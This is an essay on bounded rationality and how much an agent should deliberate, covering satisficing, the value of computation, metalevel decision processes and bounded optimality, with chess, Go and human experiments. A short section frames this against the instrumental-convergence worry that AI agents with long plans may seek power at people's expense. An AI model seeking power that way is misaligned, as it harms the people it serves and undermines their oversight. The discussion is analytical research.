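# How much a bounded agent should plan before acting, and what this means for the risk of power-seeking

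## Bounded agents, planning and the worry about power

A bounded agent is a decision-maker whose limited time, memory and computing power affect what it does. People, companies, robots and AI systems are all bounded agents. Since about 1950, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied how such an agent should choose, and in particular how much it should think before acting. The question now also comes up in AI safety, because a well-known argument that advanced AI systems would seek power over people depends on the assumption that those systems plan far ahead.

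Timed chess shows the problem on a small scale. Each player has, say, ten minutes for the whole game and loses if the time runs out. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) compares a position where thinking longer helps with one where it doesn't. In the first, taking a pawn with the queen looks good to Black at a glance, but a longer search shows that once the queen moves away from the black king, White can sacrifice a rook and go on to force checkmate. Black should offer to trade queens instead. In the second, the move that looks best at a glance is still the best after a long search, so thinking longer only leaves Black less time for the rest of the game.

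The player is an agent, meaning something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and her goal is to win. Deliberation is any computation she does before moving in order to move better. Planning is deliberation that works through sequences, such as "I take the pawn, he gives up the rook, I must recapture". Her policy is the rule that links each situation to the move she would make in it, and it need not come from planning on the spot. A player who has memorised an opening can play a dozen good moves without working anything out, which is why Russek and colleagues left the first moves of every game out of their data.

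Most theories of choice express an agent's goal by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the agent. In chess, a win could count as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A move's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A sacrifice that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, while a quiet move that is sure to draw has 0.5. On the classical view, a rational agent picks the move with the highest expected utility, so it plays the sacrifice.

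John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized this view in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out their conditions. The agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. It values no outcome infinitely more than another. If it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't change that preference. For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The conditions cover only the agent's preferences, not the work of finding the best gamble.

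Real players do seem to ration that work sensibly. Russek and colleagues took about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess and had a chess program, Stockfish, pick a move in each position twice, once after a very shallow search and once after a deep one. They measured how much thinking could help by the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as judged by the deep search. Players thought for longer where it could help more, under all eleven time limits in the data. In ten-minute games, a rise in the benefit from nothing to 40 percentage points went with about 6.7 seconds of extra thought; in one-minute games it went with about two thirds of a second. Stronger players' thinking time tracked the benefit more closely. Players also slowed down in positions where a long search didn't change the best move but easily could have, as one would expect, since they can't know the result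 of a calculation before doing it. The study doesn't show how players recognise a position that deserves more thought.

### The standard model of an agent's problem

Computer scientists usually describe a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and rewards, which are numbers the agent receives along the way. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, with a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value and one fifty steps away about 0.5%.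 If $\gamma$ is 0.99, they keep about 90% and 61%. A policy here gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy gives the largest expected discounted total from any starting state.

An optimal policy in this sense ignores the computation needed to find it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, takes that computation into account. Time passes in steps, and the agent must output something at every step. While its program is still computing, it outputs a null action and the environment keeps changing. A perfectly rational agent would have to maximise expected utility at every instant, but choosing an action takes computing time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists in any non-trivial environment. Knowing that a program would eventually find the right action is little help either, since, as they note, a chess program of that kind may take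 $10^{50}$ times too long to find the right move.

Thinking can also compete with acting for energy as well as time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a thesis, gives the example of a mobile robot that draws on the same energy supply to compute and to move. The thesis also points out that an action's value depends on the thinking the agent will do afterwards. A chess player short of time may do well to ignore a complicated move, even a strong one, because she won't be able to think through the positions it leads to.

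### Simon, Good and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who coined the term "bounded rationality", came to the subject through a study of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department managed the programme together. Their heads agreed on its aims but quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have moved money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they did not do this because they had no way of measuring what a dollar did in either.

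Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaced the maximising agent with one that sets an aspiration level, looks at options as they come up, and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon later named this procedure satisficing. In his main example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is acceptable, refuses anything less and sells to the first buyer who offers that much. Her aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they do not, so she will probably sell in the end.

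In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon works out what a fully rational seller would do, which shows how much less a satisficing seller needs to know. On any given day, the rational seller should accept an offer only if it beats what she can expect to get by waiting. She calculates that figure by working backwards from the last day. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and she must sell on the last day at whatever price is offered. She can then expect $15,000 on the last day, so on the day before she should accept nothing lower. Half of that day's possible offers are higher, averaging $17,500, so her expected price going into that day is $16,250, and this is the lowest offer she should accept one day earlier. The arithmetic is easy, but she needs the odds of every offer on every future day. Simon's satisficing seller doesn't have those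 odds, so she starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts her price until someone meets it.

Satisficing can greatly reduce how much an agent has to search. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each side) can go in about $10^{24}$ legal ways. Simon tested a satisficing procedure on two such positions. The player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. He noted that the method depends on chess players being able to recognise a fair share of winning positions as winning.

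The British statistician I. J. Good kept the idea that a rational agent maximises, but changed what it maximises. He had observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. By 1971 he was distinguishing "type I" rationality, the ordinary maximising of expected utility, from "type II", which also takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. Someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so under the ordinary theory she must compute it, even when the prize isn't worth the effort. A type II agent would guess in that case. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox.

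One difficulty is that working out how much to think also takes thought. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) describe this as a second decision problem that uses the same limited resources as the original one. One response is to assess whole programs instead of single decisions, and ask which program would do best on a given machine in given environments. This standard is known as bounded optimality.

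Simon's objection to maximising with the costs included was more practical. He had shown in 1956 that search could be treated this way, with the agent looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. But to follow this rule, an agent must estimate both quantities in a situation already too complicated for it to optimise, whereas satisficing requires neither estimate. Simon allowed that the two approaches might lead to the same choices in the long run, as aspiration levels adjust to experience.

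### Little computing, short horizons and modest goals

An agent may plan less than it would under the classical theory because it has little computing power, looks only a short way ahead, or does not want very much. People often treat these as one thing, called bounded rationality, but any one can occur without the others.

A worker puts a tenth of her wages into a pension fund every month and hopes to retire as rich as possible. Her goal is forty years away and she sets no limit on how much wealth she wants, but she chose this plan after a minute's thought, with very little computation.

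A trading firm may fill a warehouse with computers to make as much profit as possible in the next second of trading, without considering the second after that. It has plenty of computing power and an ambitious goal, but its planning horizon is short.

Engineers designing a dam might simulate a century of floods and then approve the first design that holds back a flood of a specified size. They use a lot of computation and look far ahead, but their goal is modest because a dam twice as strong would be worth nothing extra to them.

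A short horizon is also different from a steep discount rate. An agent that discounts steeply may foresee the distant future well but give it little weight, while an agent with a short horizon may care about the distant future but not plan that far ahead. The second agent can partly compensate by estimating the value of the position its plan leaves it in. Simon imagined a chess game that pays the players every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A sensible player would plan as far as the next payment and add an estimate of how good her position would be at that point. Similarly, an agent can value savings or open options without having planned how to use them.

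It is harder to tell from outside whether an agent has limited computing or modest goals, because either can lead it to satisfice. Simon anticipated the objection that a house seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Part of his answer was that offers come one at a time, so she may never have both in front of her. He also suggested that beyond a certain price, more money might matter so little to her that "satisfactory or not" describes her wishes well enough. These answers describe two different sellers. The first wants as much as she can get but satisfices because she can't work out how long to hold out, while the second is content with $16,000. Both sell to the same buyer on the same day. If each had a reliable forecast of every future offer, with $25,000 coming next week, the first would wait for it and the second would still sell today.

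### Why planning might bear on risk

How much an agent plans might matter for safety because a common worry about AI assumes agents that make long plans, and power is useful in many long plans. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for example through resources, survival or open options. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that some means serve almost any goal. If so, agents with very different goals could all come to seek those means, at people's expense. The imagined agent usually has ample computing power, a long horizon and large ambitions, whereas actual AI systems are bounded. People have thought that limits on planning could either lower or raise the risk. An agent that plans little may never find the plans in which power helps, but an agent that cannot foresee what it will need may gather resources just in case.

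## When one more step of thinking is worth its cost

Good wanted agents to count the effort of thinking when they maximise, and to do that they need a price for each piece of thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out such a price in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). At any moment an agent has a current best action, the one it would take if it had to act at once. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after it, minus that of the current best action, minus the cost of the delay. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, puts the definition in symbols, which amount to

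$$V(S) = U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha) - TC(|S|)$$

Here $S$ is the computation, $\alpha$ is the current best action, $\alpha_S$ is the action the agent prefers after $S$, $|S|$ is the time $S$ takes and $TC$ is the cost of that time. The agent doesn't know the result of $S$ beforehand, so it has to average over the possible results.

Suppose a traveller can take a direct bus, which takes 60 minutes, or a train with one change, which takes 40 minutes if she makes the connection and 84 if she misses it. She thinks these equally likely, so the train averages 62 minutes and the bus is her current best action. She can find out whether she would make the connection by working through the timetable. Half the time she would then switch to the train and save 20 minutes, so the average benefit is 10 minutes. If the timetable takes her 2 minutes, working through it has a value of 8 minutes. If it takes her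 12, the value is minus 2, and she should get on the bus without working through it.

Now suppose the train would take 65 minutes even with the connection. She would still learn something from the timetable, but nothing that would make her take the train. Thinking helps with a choice only if it might change that choice, so here the benefit is zero and any time she spends on it is wasted.

A computation can change the agent's choice by raising its estimate of another action or by lowering its estimate of the current best one. In the chess position where Black wants to take a pawn with the queen, a long search leaves Black expecting less from the game than before, but better off for having searched. The formula therefore has to compare the two actions using what the agent knows after the computation. Similar estimates for two actions aren't enough to justify more thought, because if the agent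 already knows both actions well, switching would gain it almost nothing.

Russell and Wefald's ideal agent performs whichever computation has the highest value, repeats this until no computation has positive value, and then takes its current best action. Their formula makes the simplifying assumption that the loss from delay depends only on how long the agent thinks, though it can also depend on the action. For someone deciding whether to run for a bus, each second of thought makes running less likely to succeed but doesn't make walking any worse.

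### A maximiser that settles for good enough

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an essay on whether penalising an AI agent for thinking would make it pursue its goals less extremely, uses a slot machine to show how the penalty affects a maximiser. Each time the player pays, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. She can buy as many tickets as she likes but cash only the highest. Buying a ticket represents thinking up one more plan and evaluating it.

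Say a ticket costs $c$ and her best ticket so far is $x$. A new ticket helps only if its number $u$ is above $x$, and then it helps by $u - x$. Her average gain from one more ticket is therefore

$$\int_x^1 (u - x)\,du = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2}$$

She should keep buying tickets as long as the expected gain from one more is greater than its price, $c$, and stop once her best ticket reaches $x = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$. If tickets cost more than 0.5, she shouldn't buy any.

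If each ticket costs 0.02, she should cash the first one worth at least 0.8. One ticket in five is that good, so she buys five on average and pays 0.10. The ticket she cashes is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average, which leaves her 0.8. If she held out for 0.95, the ticket she cashed would average 0.975, but she would need to buy 20 on average and would keep only 0.575. If she settled for 0.5, she would need two tickets on average and keep 0.71.

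Her average net payoff equals her threshold at any price below 0.5. A player holding a ticket exactly at the threshold neither gains nor loses on average by continuing, so continuing must be worth as much as the ticket. The same was true of Simon's fully rational house seller.

This player maximises her expected payoff throughout, although she would look like a satisficer to anyone watching. Unlike someone who is content with 0.8 whatever tickets cost, she would raise her threshold to 0.98 if the price fell to 0.0002 each, and would then buy 50 tickets on average. She also needs to know the odds, as Simon's rational seller does.

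### Answers that improve with time

The ticket buyer compares separate options, but many computations improve a single answer little by little. A program that plans a delivery round can start with any route that visits every address and then keep swapping stops to shorten it. In the 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy named such programs anytime algorithms. They have an answer ready whenever someone interrupts them, and the answer tends to get better the longer they run. A programmer can run one on many sample problems and record the average quality of its answers after each length of time. If the agent measures quality and the loss from running longer in the same units, it should stop when quality no longer rises faster than the loss.

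Suppose an answer's quality after $t$ seconds of thinking is $1 - e^{-t/10}$, and the agent's score is that quality minus 0.01 for each second. Quality rises by $\frac{1}{10}e^{-t/10}$ per second, and the agent should stop when this rate falls to 0.01. That happens when $e^{-t/10} = 0.1$, at $t = 10 \ln 10$, or about 23 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.9, and subtracting 0.23 for time leaves a score of 0.67. Stopping after either 10 or 46 seconds would give a score of about 0.53. If the deduction were 0.02 per second, the agent should stop after about 16 seconds, and if it were 0.1 or more, the agent shouldn't start.

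These times are based on averages over many problems. Eric Horvitz built a program, Protos, that also tracked its progress on the current problem. As it refined its probability estimates, it used that progress to find the best time to stop and act.

Some programs, which Shlomo Zilberstein called contract algorithms, need to know their time limit at the start. One that expects ten seconds may have no answer after nine. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can still use such a program by running it for one second, then again for two, four, eight and so on, keeping the last finished answer. If the deadline comes just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the agent has a four-second answer. After the first run, the agent never takes more than four times as long to get its answer as it would have if it had known the deadline. Hüllermeier and colleagues place both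 kinds of program under Zilberstein's account of bounded rationality, in which an agent takes its way of deliberating as given and controls it as well as possible.

The rule of stopping when quality rises too slowly works only when further thinking has diminishing returns. In a search for a mathematical proof, the quality of the answer may stay at zero for a long time and then jump at the last step. An agent that looked only at the present rate of improvement would give up immediately.

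### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

A similar problem comes up when an agent values its computations one at a time. Suppose the traveller's train route has two changes. It takes 40 minutes if she makes both connections and 84 if she misses either. She has an even chance of making each connection, and checking one takes her 2 minutes. The train now takes 73 minutes on average, much longer than the bus.

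Checking one connection can't change her choice. If she would miss it, she takes the bus, and if she would make it, the train's average drops to 62 minutes and she still takes the bus. One check on its own therefore loses her the 2 minutes it takes, and an agent that judges each computation as if it were the last would not start. But if she learns that she would make the first connection, she is in the same position as in the example with a single change, where looking at the timetable was worth 8 minutes. She has an even chance of getting there, so the first check is worth half of 8 minutes, less the 2 it takes, or 2 minutes.

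In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) use the term "single-step assumption" for the shortcut of treating each computation as if it were the last. They showed that the assumption doesn't hold in general, but used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

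A full treatment has to value a computation by everything it may lead to. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, do this by describing deliberation as a Markov decision process in its own right, the metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, as they stand after the computations it has done so far. In each state the agent can either run another computation or stop. A computation costs $c$ and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that follow from what it already believes. When it stops, it receives the expected utility of the action that then looks best. A policy for this process gives the next computation, or the order to stop, for every state of belief. Its value is

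$$E\left[\max_i \mu_i - cN\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations the agent ends up doing and $\mu_i$ is the utility it expects from action $i$ when it stops. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the reason why planning needs this treatment: the value of exploring one branch of a tree of future moves depends on whether the agent will go on to explore others.

Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule's only possible error is stopping too soon. If thinking once more and then stopping beats stopping now, the best way of continuing must beat it too. They also proved that stopping is optimal if the rule calls for it now and in every state the agent could still reach. The ticket game meets this condition because the player's best ticket never gets worse, so once another ticket isn't worth buying, it never will be.

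The loss from stopping early can be large. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that must predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price will go up or down. It gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. It can deliberate for up to 29 rounds, each of which yields one piece of evidence and subtracts a fixed amount from its score. At first it favours neither outcome. After one piece of evidence it leans towards one of them, and a contrary piece would only bring it back to even. Since one more piece can't give it a reason to change its prediction, an agent following the one-step rule always stops here, however small that amount is.

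Callaway and colleagues compared the one-step rule with a rule learned by a program. The true value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by learning everything relevant at once. Their program mixed these two values, subtracted an estimate of future costs, and tuned the mixture by trial and error. At costs where more than one piece of evidence was worth having, the learned rule did 7% to 36% better than the one-step rule, with an average of about 20%, and was never more than about 5% below the optimum.

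The value of perfect information also limits how long an agent should expect to think. Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. On a single occasion, though, the agent may exceed this limit. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an old plan that works half the time and a new plan that is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. It can simulate the new plan as often as it likes, at a cost that we can set at 0.005 per simulation. Knowing the new plan's true rate would be worth about 0.083, so the agent can't expect to run more than about 17 simulations, and under the optimal policy it averages 3.6. But whenever it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation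 was worth its cost, another is too, however many it has already run. About one time in 650, it runs more than 16 simulations, and their total cost exceeds the value of knowing the true rate.

The best computation to do can depend on options that it doesn't evaluate. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a risky action worth −1.5 or 1.5, a solid one worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback whose value the agent already knows. Each uncertain action is equally likely to have either value, and finding out which it has lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the fallback is useless, the agent should investigate the risky action first, because it would probably have to use the solid one anyway. If the fallback is worth 1, the agent should investigate the solid action first, because it can use the fallback if the result is bad.

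Solving a metalevel process exactly usually takes far more computing than the original decision is worth, so working programs approximate it. Hay and colleagues tried this with Pachi, a strong Go program. Such programs evaluate a move by simulating many continuations of the game. They usually choose which continuation to simulate using a rule from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine costs the gambler money. The rule therefore tends to avoid moves that look poor, although simulating a poor move takes no more computing than simulating a good one. It also doesn't specify when to stop simulating.

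Hay and colleagues' version estimated how much additional simulations could improve the choice of move, stopped when the estimate was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations allotted per move, it won 64% of its games against the usual method. Its advantage was greatest when the allotment was moderate. With very few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little in later turns. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay later had a program learn which computations to do in the board game Hex. The program started from the usual method and learned to beat it when both could do only a small number of computations.

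### Tests on people

In 2022 psychologists at Princeton, Berkeley and other institutions reported four experiments on whether people plan as the theory recommends. Researchers can't observe thoughts directly, so they had participants plan by clicking a mouse. The screen showed a web with 16 spots, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants had to move a spider through the web in three steps and collect as many points as possible. They could click on a spot to see its value, but had to wait three seconds each time. Each click represented one computation, and the wait represented its cost. The game has more than four billion possible states of belief, but the researchers computed the optimal policy and compared participants' clicks with it.

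In the first experiment, participants earned on average 0.92 fewer points per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. About 82% of their clicks were on a path that looked best so far, compared with 52% for random clicking. The optimal policy also follows promising paths in this game, and does so more strictly when clicks are expensive. Like the optimal policy, people tended to stop clicking once one path was well ahead of the next best, though the size of the lead affected them much less than it should have.

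The optimal policy best predicted the clicks of 45 participants, and simple rules that follow the best path so far did so for 41 others. This result is hard to interpret because the simple rules do almost as well as the optimal policy in this game. The one-step rule predicted people's clicks much worse than either.

A better test was to change the game and see whether people changed their strategy. When the large gains and losses were all at the start of the paths, the best strategy was to look at the start of each path before going deeper. When they were all at the end, it was better to follow one path to its end before trying another. Participants adapted in both cases. In a further experiment, they could click on the spots in any order, and when the largest values were at the end, they most often started there and worked backwards.

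Where planning forwards had no particular advantage, people still did it in 92% of clicks, compared with 76% for the optimal policy. The theory doesn't explain this habit, but it did them little harm. In a last experiment, in which people looked up hotel prices for a road trip, they were more likely to break the habit when that was useful. Clicking through a web with a fixed delay may lead people to plan differently than they do in their heads.

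The chess games that Russek and colleagues analysed had no such artificial delays, but they also had no stated penalty for a second of thought, so the researchers worked one out from the results. They grouped positions by the seconds a player had left and how good her position was, and counted how often players in each group won. The drop in the winning rate as the clock runs down is what a player loses by using time, in the same unit as the benefit of a better move. This loss rose faster than in proportion to the time spent, and a given number of seconds lowered the winning rate more when fewer were left.

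If every second of thinking cost the same, a player should be willing to think twice as long for twice the benefit. But if thinking for $t$ seconds costs $a t^b$, with $b$ greater than 1, the longest time worth spending on a benefit $B$ is $(B/a)^{1/b}$. With $b = 2$, four times the benefit justifies only twice the time. Players' thinking time did level off in this way as the benefit grew, and the square root of the benefit predicted thinking time better than the benefit itself did.

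For single moves, thinking time was only weakly correlated with the benefit of thinking, mostly around 0.1 to 0.2 within a player's game, and the correlation was only modestly higher for strong players than for weak ones. Players also responded to the clock less than they should have. Given the measured disadvantage of using up time, they should have moved faster and faster as their time ran down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that players often settle on their openings before the game, so thinking during early moves helps them less than a comparison of Stockfish's searches implies.

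## Deciding how long to decide, and bounded optimality

A metalevel decision process sets out which computations are worth doing, but solving it also takes computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She can name a sum at once or work one out using a method, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast of her income. She could also spend time comparing methods, and more time deciding how carefully to compare them. Each step uses some of the time she was trying to ration, and there is no obvious last step. This is known as the regress problem.

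Economists who include the effort of thinking in their models usually stop after one step. For example, they replace the question of how much a person should save with that of how much effort she should put into deciding, and they assume she answers this second question perfectly. The people in such a model make imperfect choices but put the right amount of effort into them. However, the second question is often harder than the first, so someone who can't answer the first perfectly is unlikely to do better with the second.

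One defence of stopping after one step is that people learn how much effort to put into a decision by facing similar ones repeatedly. This works only if the decisions stay hard enough to need thought, the best amount of effort is the same each time, and people actually find that amount. Otherwise, economists stop after one step mainly because it is convenient.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether it is consistent to assume that a limited agent chooses the best way to decide. In one of his examples, an agent can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so it regards both sums as possible, although one is logically impossible. It could test the number on a computer, but it may not know whether the computer can handle the test, so it could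 also look for a better method first. Each new option adds uncertainty, and the agent can then consider ways of reducing that too.

Lipman proved that this list of options eventually stops growing. Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever isn't generally enough, because a procedure that uses a computation from every level doesn't belong to any of them. But we can add a level that comes after all the numbered ones, then another after that, and continue until a new level adds nothing. For the proof, Lipman assumes a limit on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation, though this limit can be infinite. The final list contains every way the agent could improve its view of the listed options, and Lipman argues that the agent must then choose whichever option looks best to it.

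This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the agent decide. Only the economist building the model goes through the levels, and the proof gives no method for constructing the final list. The proof also takes the agent's view of its options as given, even if that view is mistaken, so an agent that wrongly believed thinking never helps would count as choosing optimally.

Thorstad doubts that people face problems with so many levels, since each level is harder to think about than the last and the benefits soon shrink. He prefers to judge each level separately. An amount to save is rational if no other amount has a higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected utility after accounting for the time and effort it takes. So the saver may deliberate rationally and still save the wrong amount. She faces only the levels at which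 she can do something, probably the first few, and at some of them it may be rational not to deliberate. This explains why she needn't keep deliberating at higher levels forever, but she still has to find a good method at the levels she does face.

Thorstad points out that satisficing doesn't remove the difficulty, because people often deliberate about what standard to set and in what order to look at their options. He also reports that Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, found a solution to the regress only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world, which would mean ignoring their evidence.

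### How hard it is to choose what to think about

Even one step of the regress can be too hard for a computer to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot at a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 to the robot, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0, but a mistake would destroy it. It should therefore walk away unless it is certain what the gap is.

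The robot can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen for it to land, or check whether it can walk around the gap. Each test may rule out some possibilities. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is in a building, because no other test could settle the matter by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop something first and choose the second test based on what it hears. This plan has an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for any plan that starts with another test.

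In the general problem, the agent faces many possible situations and many tests, and must determine whether some plan with a given number of tests reaches a given expected utility. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computer takes. One such problem is working out how best to play a long game against chance.

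They also studied a newspaper company that has five hours to improve the delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for every hour of computing. In their example, the best plan for five hours is to spend three on one city and two on another, but the best plan for six is to spend them all on the third city, so an extra hour can change the whole plan. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed plan is easy to check but no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Deciding which of several options to investigate first is at least this hard, even when the agent can investigate each option only once and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

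These results concern the hardest cases as problems get larger, and Conitzer and Sandholm don't present them as an argument against metareasoning. The robot with three tests could try every plan. The newspaper's problem also becomes easy if additional computing always brings diminishing returns, because the company can give each minute to the city where it saves the most. But programs often need setup time before they improve anything, and in those cases returns don't diminish from the start.

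### From the best thoughts to the best program

Russell and Subramanian propose looking for the best program instead of the best computations. They compare this standard, called bounded optimality, with three others. A chess program playing under tournament rules on an ordinary PC illustrates all four.

Perfect rationality requires the program to make the best move at every instant, with no time to work it out. Calculative rationality requires only that it eventually find the move that was best when it started computing. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this second standard, although it would run out of time and lose long before it finished.

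Metalevel rationality requires the program to examine whichever positions lead to the best choice of move in the time it has. Working out which positions those are may take longer than examining them, and this standard doesn't count that time. Bounded optimality requires the program to score at least as well on average, over all the games it may have to play, as any other program that could run on the same PC.

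A bounded-optimal chess program must exist because a computer can hold only finitely many programs. A PC with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score. The best program may waste time on some moves and blunder on others, as long as no other program does better overall.

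Formally, the definition needs a machine $M$, a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments with a probability $p(E)$ for each, and a utility function $U$ that scores everything that happens in an environment from start to finish. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $h(l, M, E)$ is what happens when program $l$ runs on $M$ in environment $E$, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(h(l, M, E))$$

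No separate term penalizes thinking, because $U$ also depends on what happens while the program computes, including while it chooses what to compute. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not represent it.

### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has to deal with each letter before the next arrives. It can use several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Its program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the letter if none has.

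If the time between letters is fixed, the best program is the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is again a single network, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting the time penalty. A list of several networks can be better when the machine doesn't know when the next letter will come.

Suppose one network takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and another takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The fast network has an 80% chance of finishing before then, so on its own it sorts 48% of letters correctly. The slow one has a 40% chance and sorts 36% correctly. If the machine runs the fast one and then the slow one, they finish after 2 and 8 seconds. The machine then has a 60% chance of using the fast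 network's answer and a 20% chance of using the slow one's, so it sorts 54% correctly.

Russell and Subramanian gave a method for finding the best list and tested it in a simulation with 40 networks. The machine did best when letter arrivals averaged about six a minute. At that rate, the best list scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as the times between letters became more variable. Russell and Subramanian proved that these lists are optimal, but only among programs that run the available networks in a fixed order.

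### Allowing for a faster machine

Finding the very best program is usually unrealistic for anything more complicated, and a small change to the machine might change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant differences in speed, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms. A program $l$ has this property if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

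$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every other program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$. Here $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is the program's score in the worst environment of complexity $n$. In other words, the program needs only a machine that is faster by a fixed factor to match any rival, however complicated the environment becomes.

With this looser standard, a single program can handle any deadline. It uses the doubling method for contract algorithms, except that the designer supplies a separate program for each time limit. If each is exactly optimal for its own deadline, the combined program needs a machine four times faster to do at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. If the separate programs themselves need faster machines to match the best programs for their deadlines, the total speed-up required is four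 times the largest of theirs.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline could come at any time in the next 10 seconds, an optimal program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, so it has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7. On a machine four times faster, the universal program has an answer worth 0.7 in less than 4 seconds. In the letter-sorting simulation, the universal program on the faster machine was quicker and more accurate than the optimal lists at every arrival rate.

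The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. This is easy if a signal marks the deadline, as in the sorting machine. If instead the result loses value as time passes, the designer must give the program an aspiration level, which is the quality at which it stops. The program then satisfices, but someone else has to calculate the right level, which is the quality that the best program for that loss of value would reach.

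### Who chooses the program?

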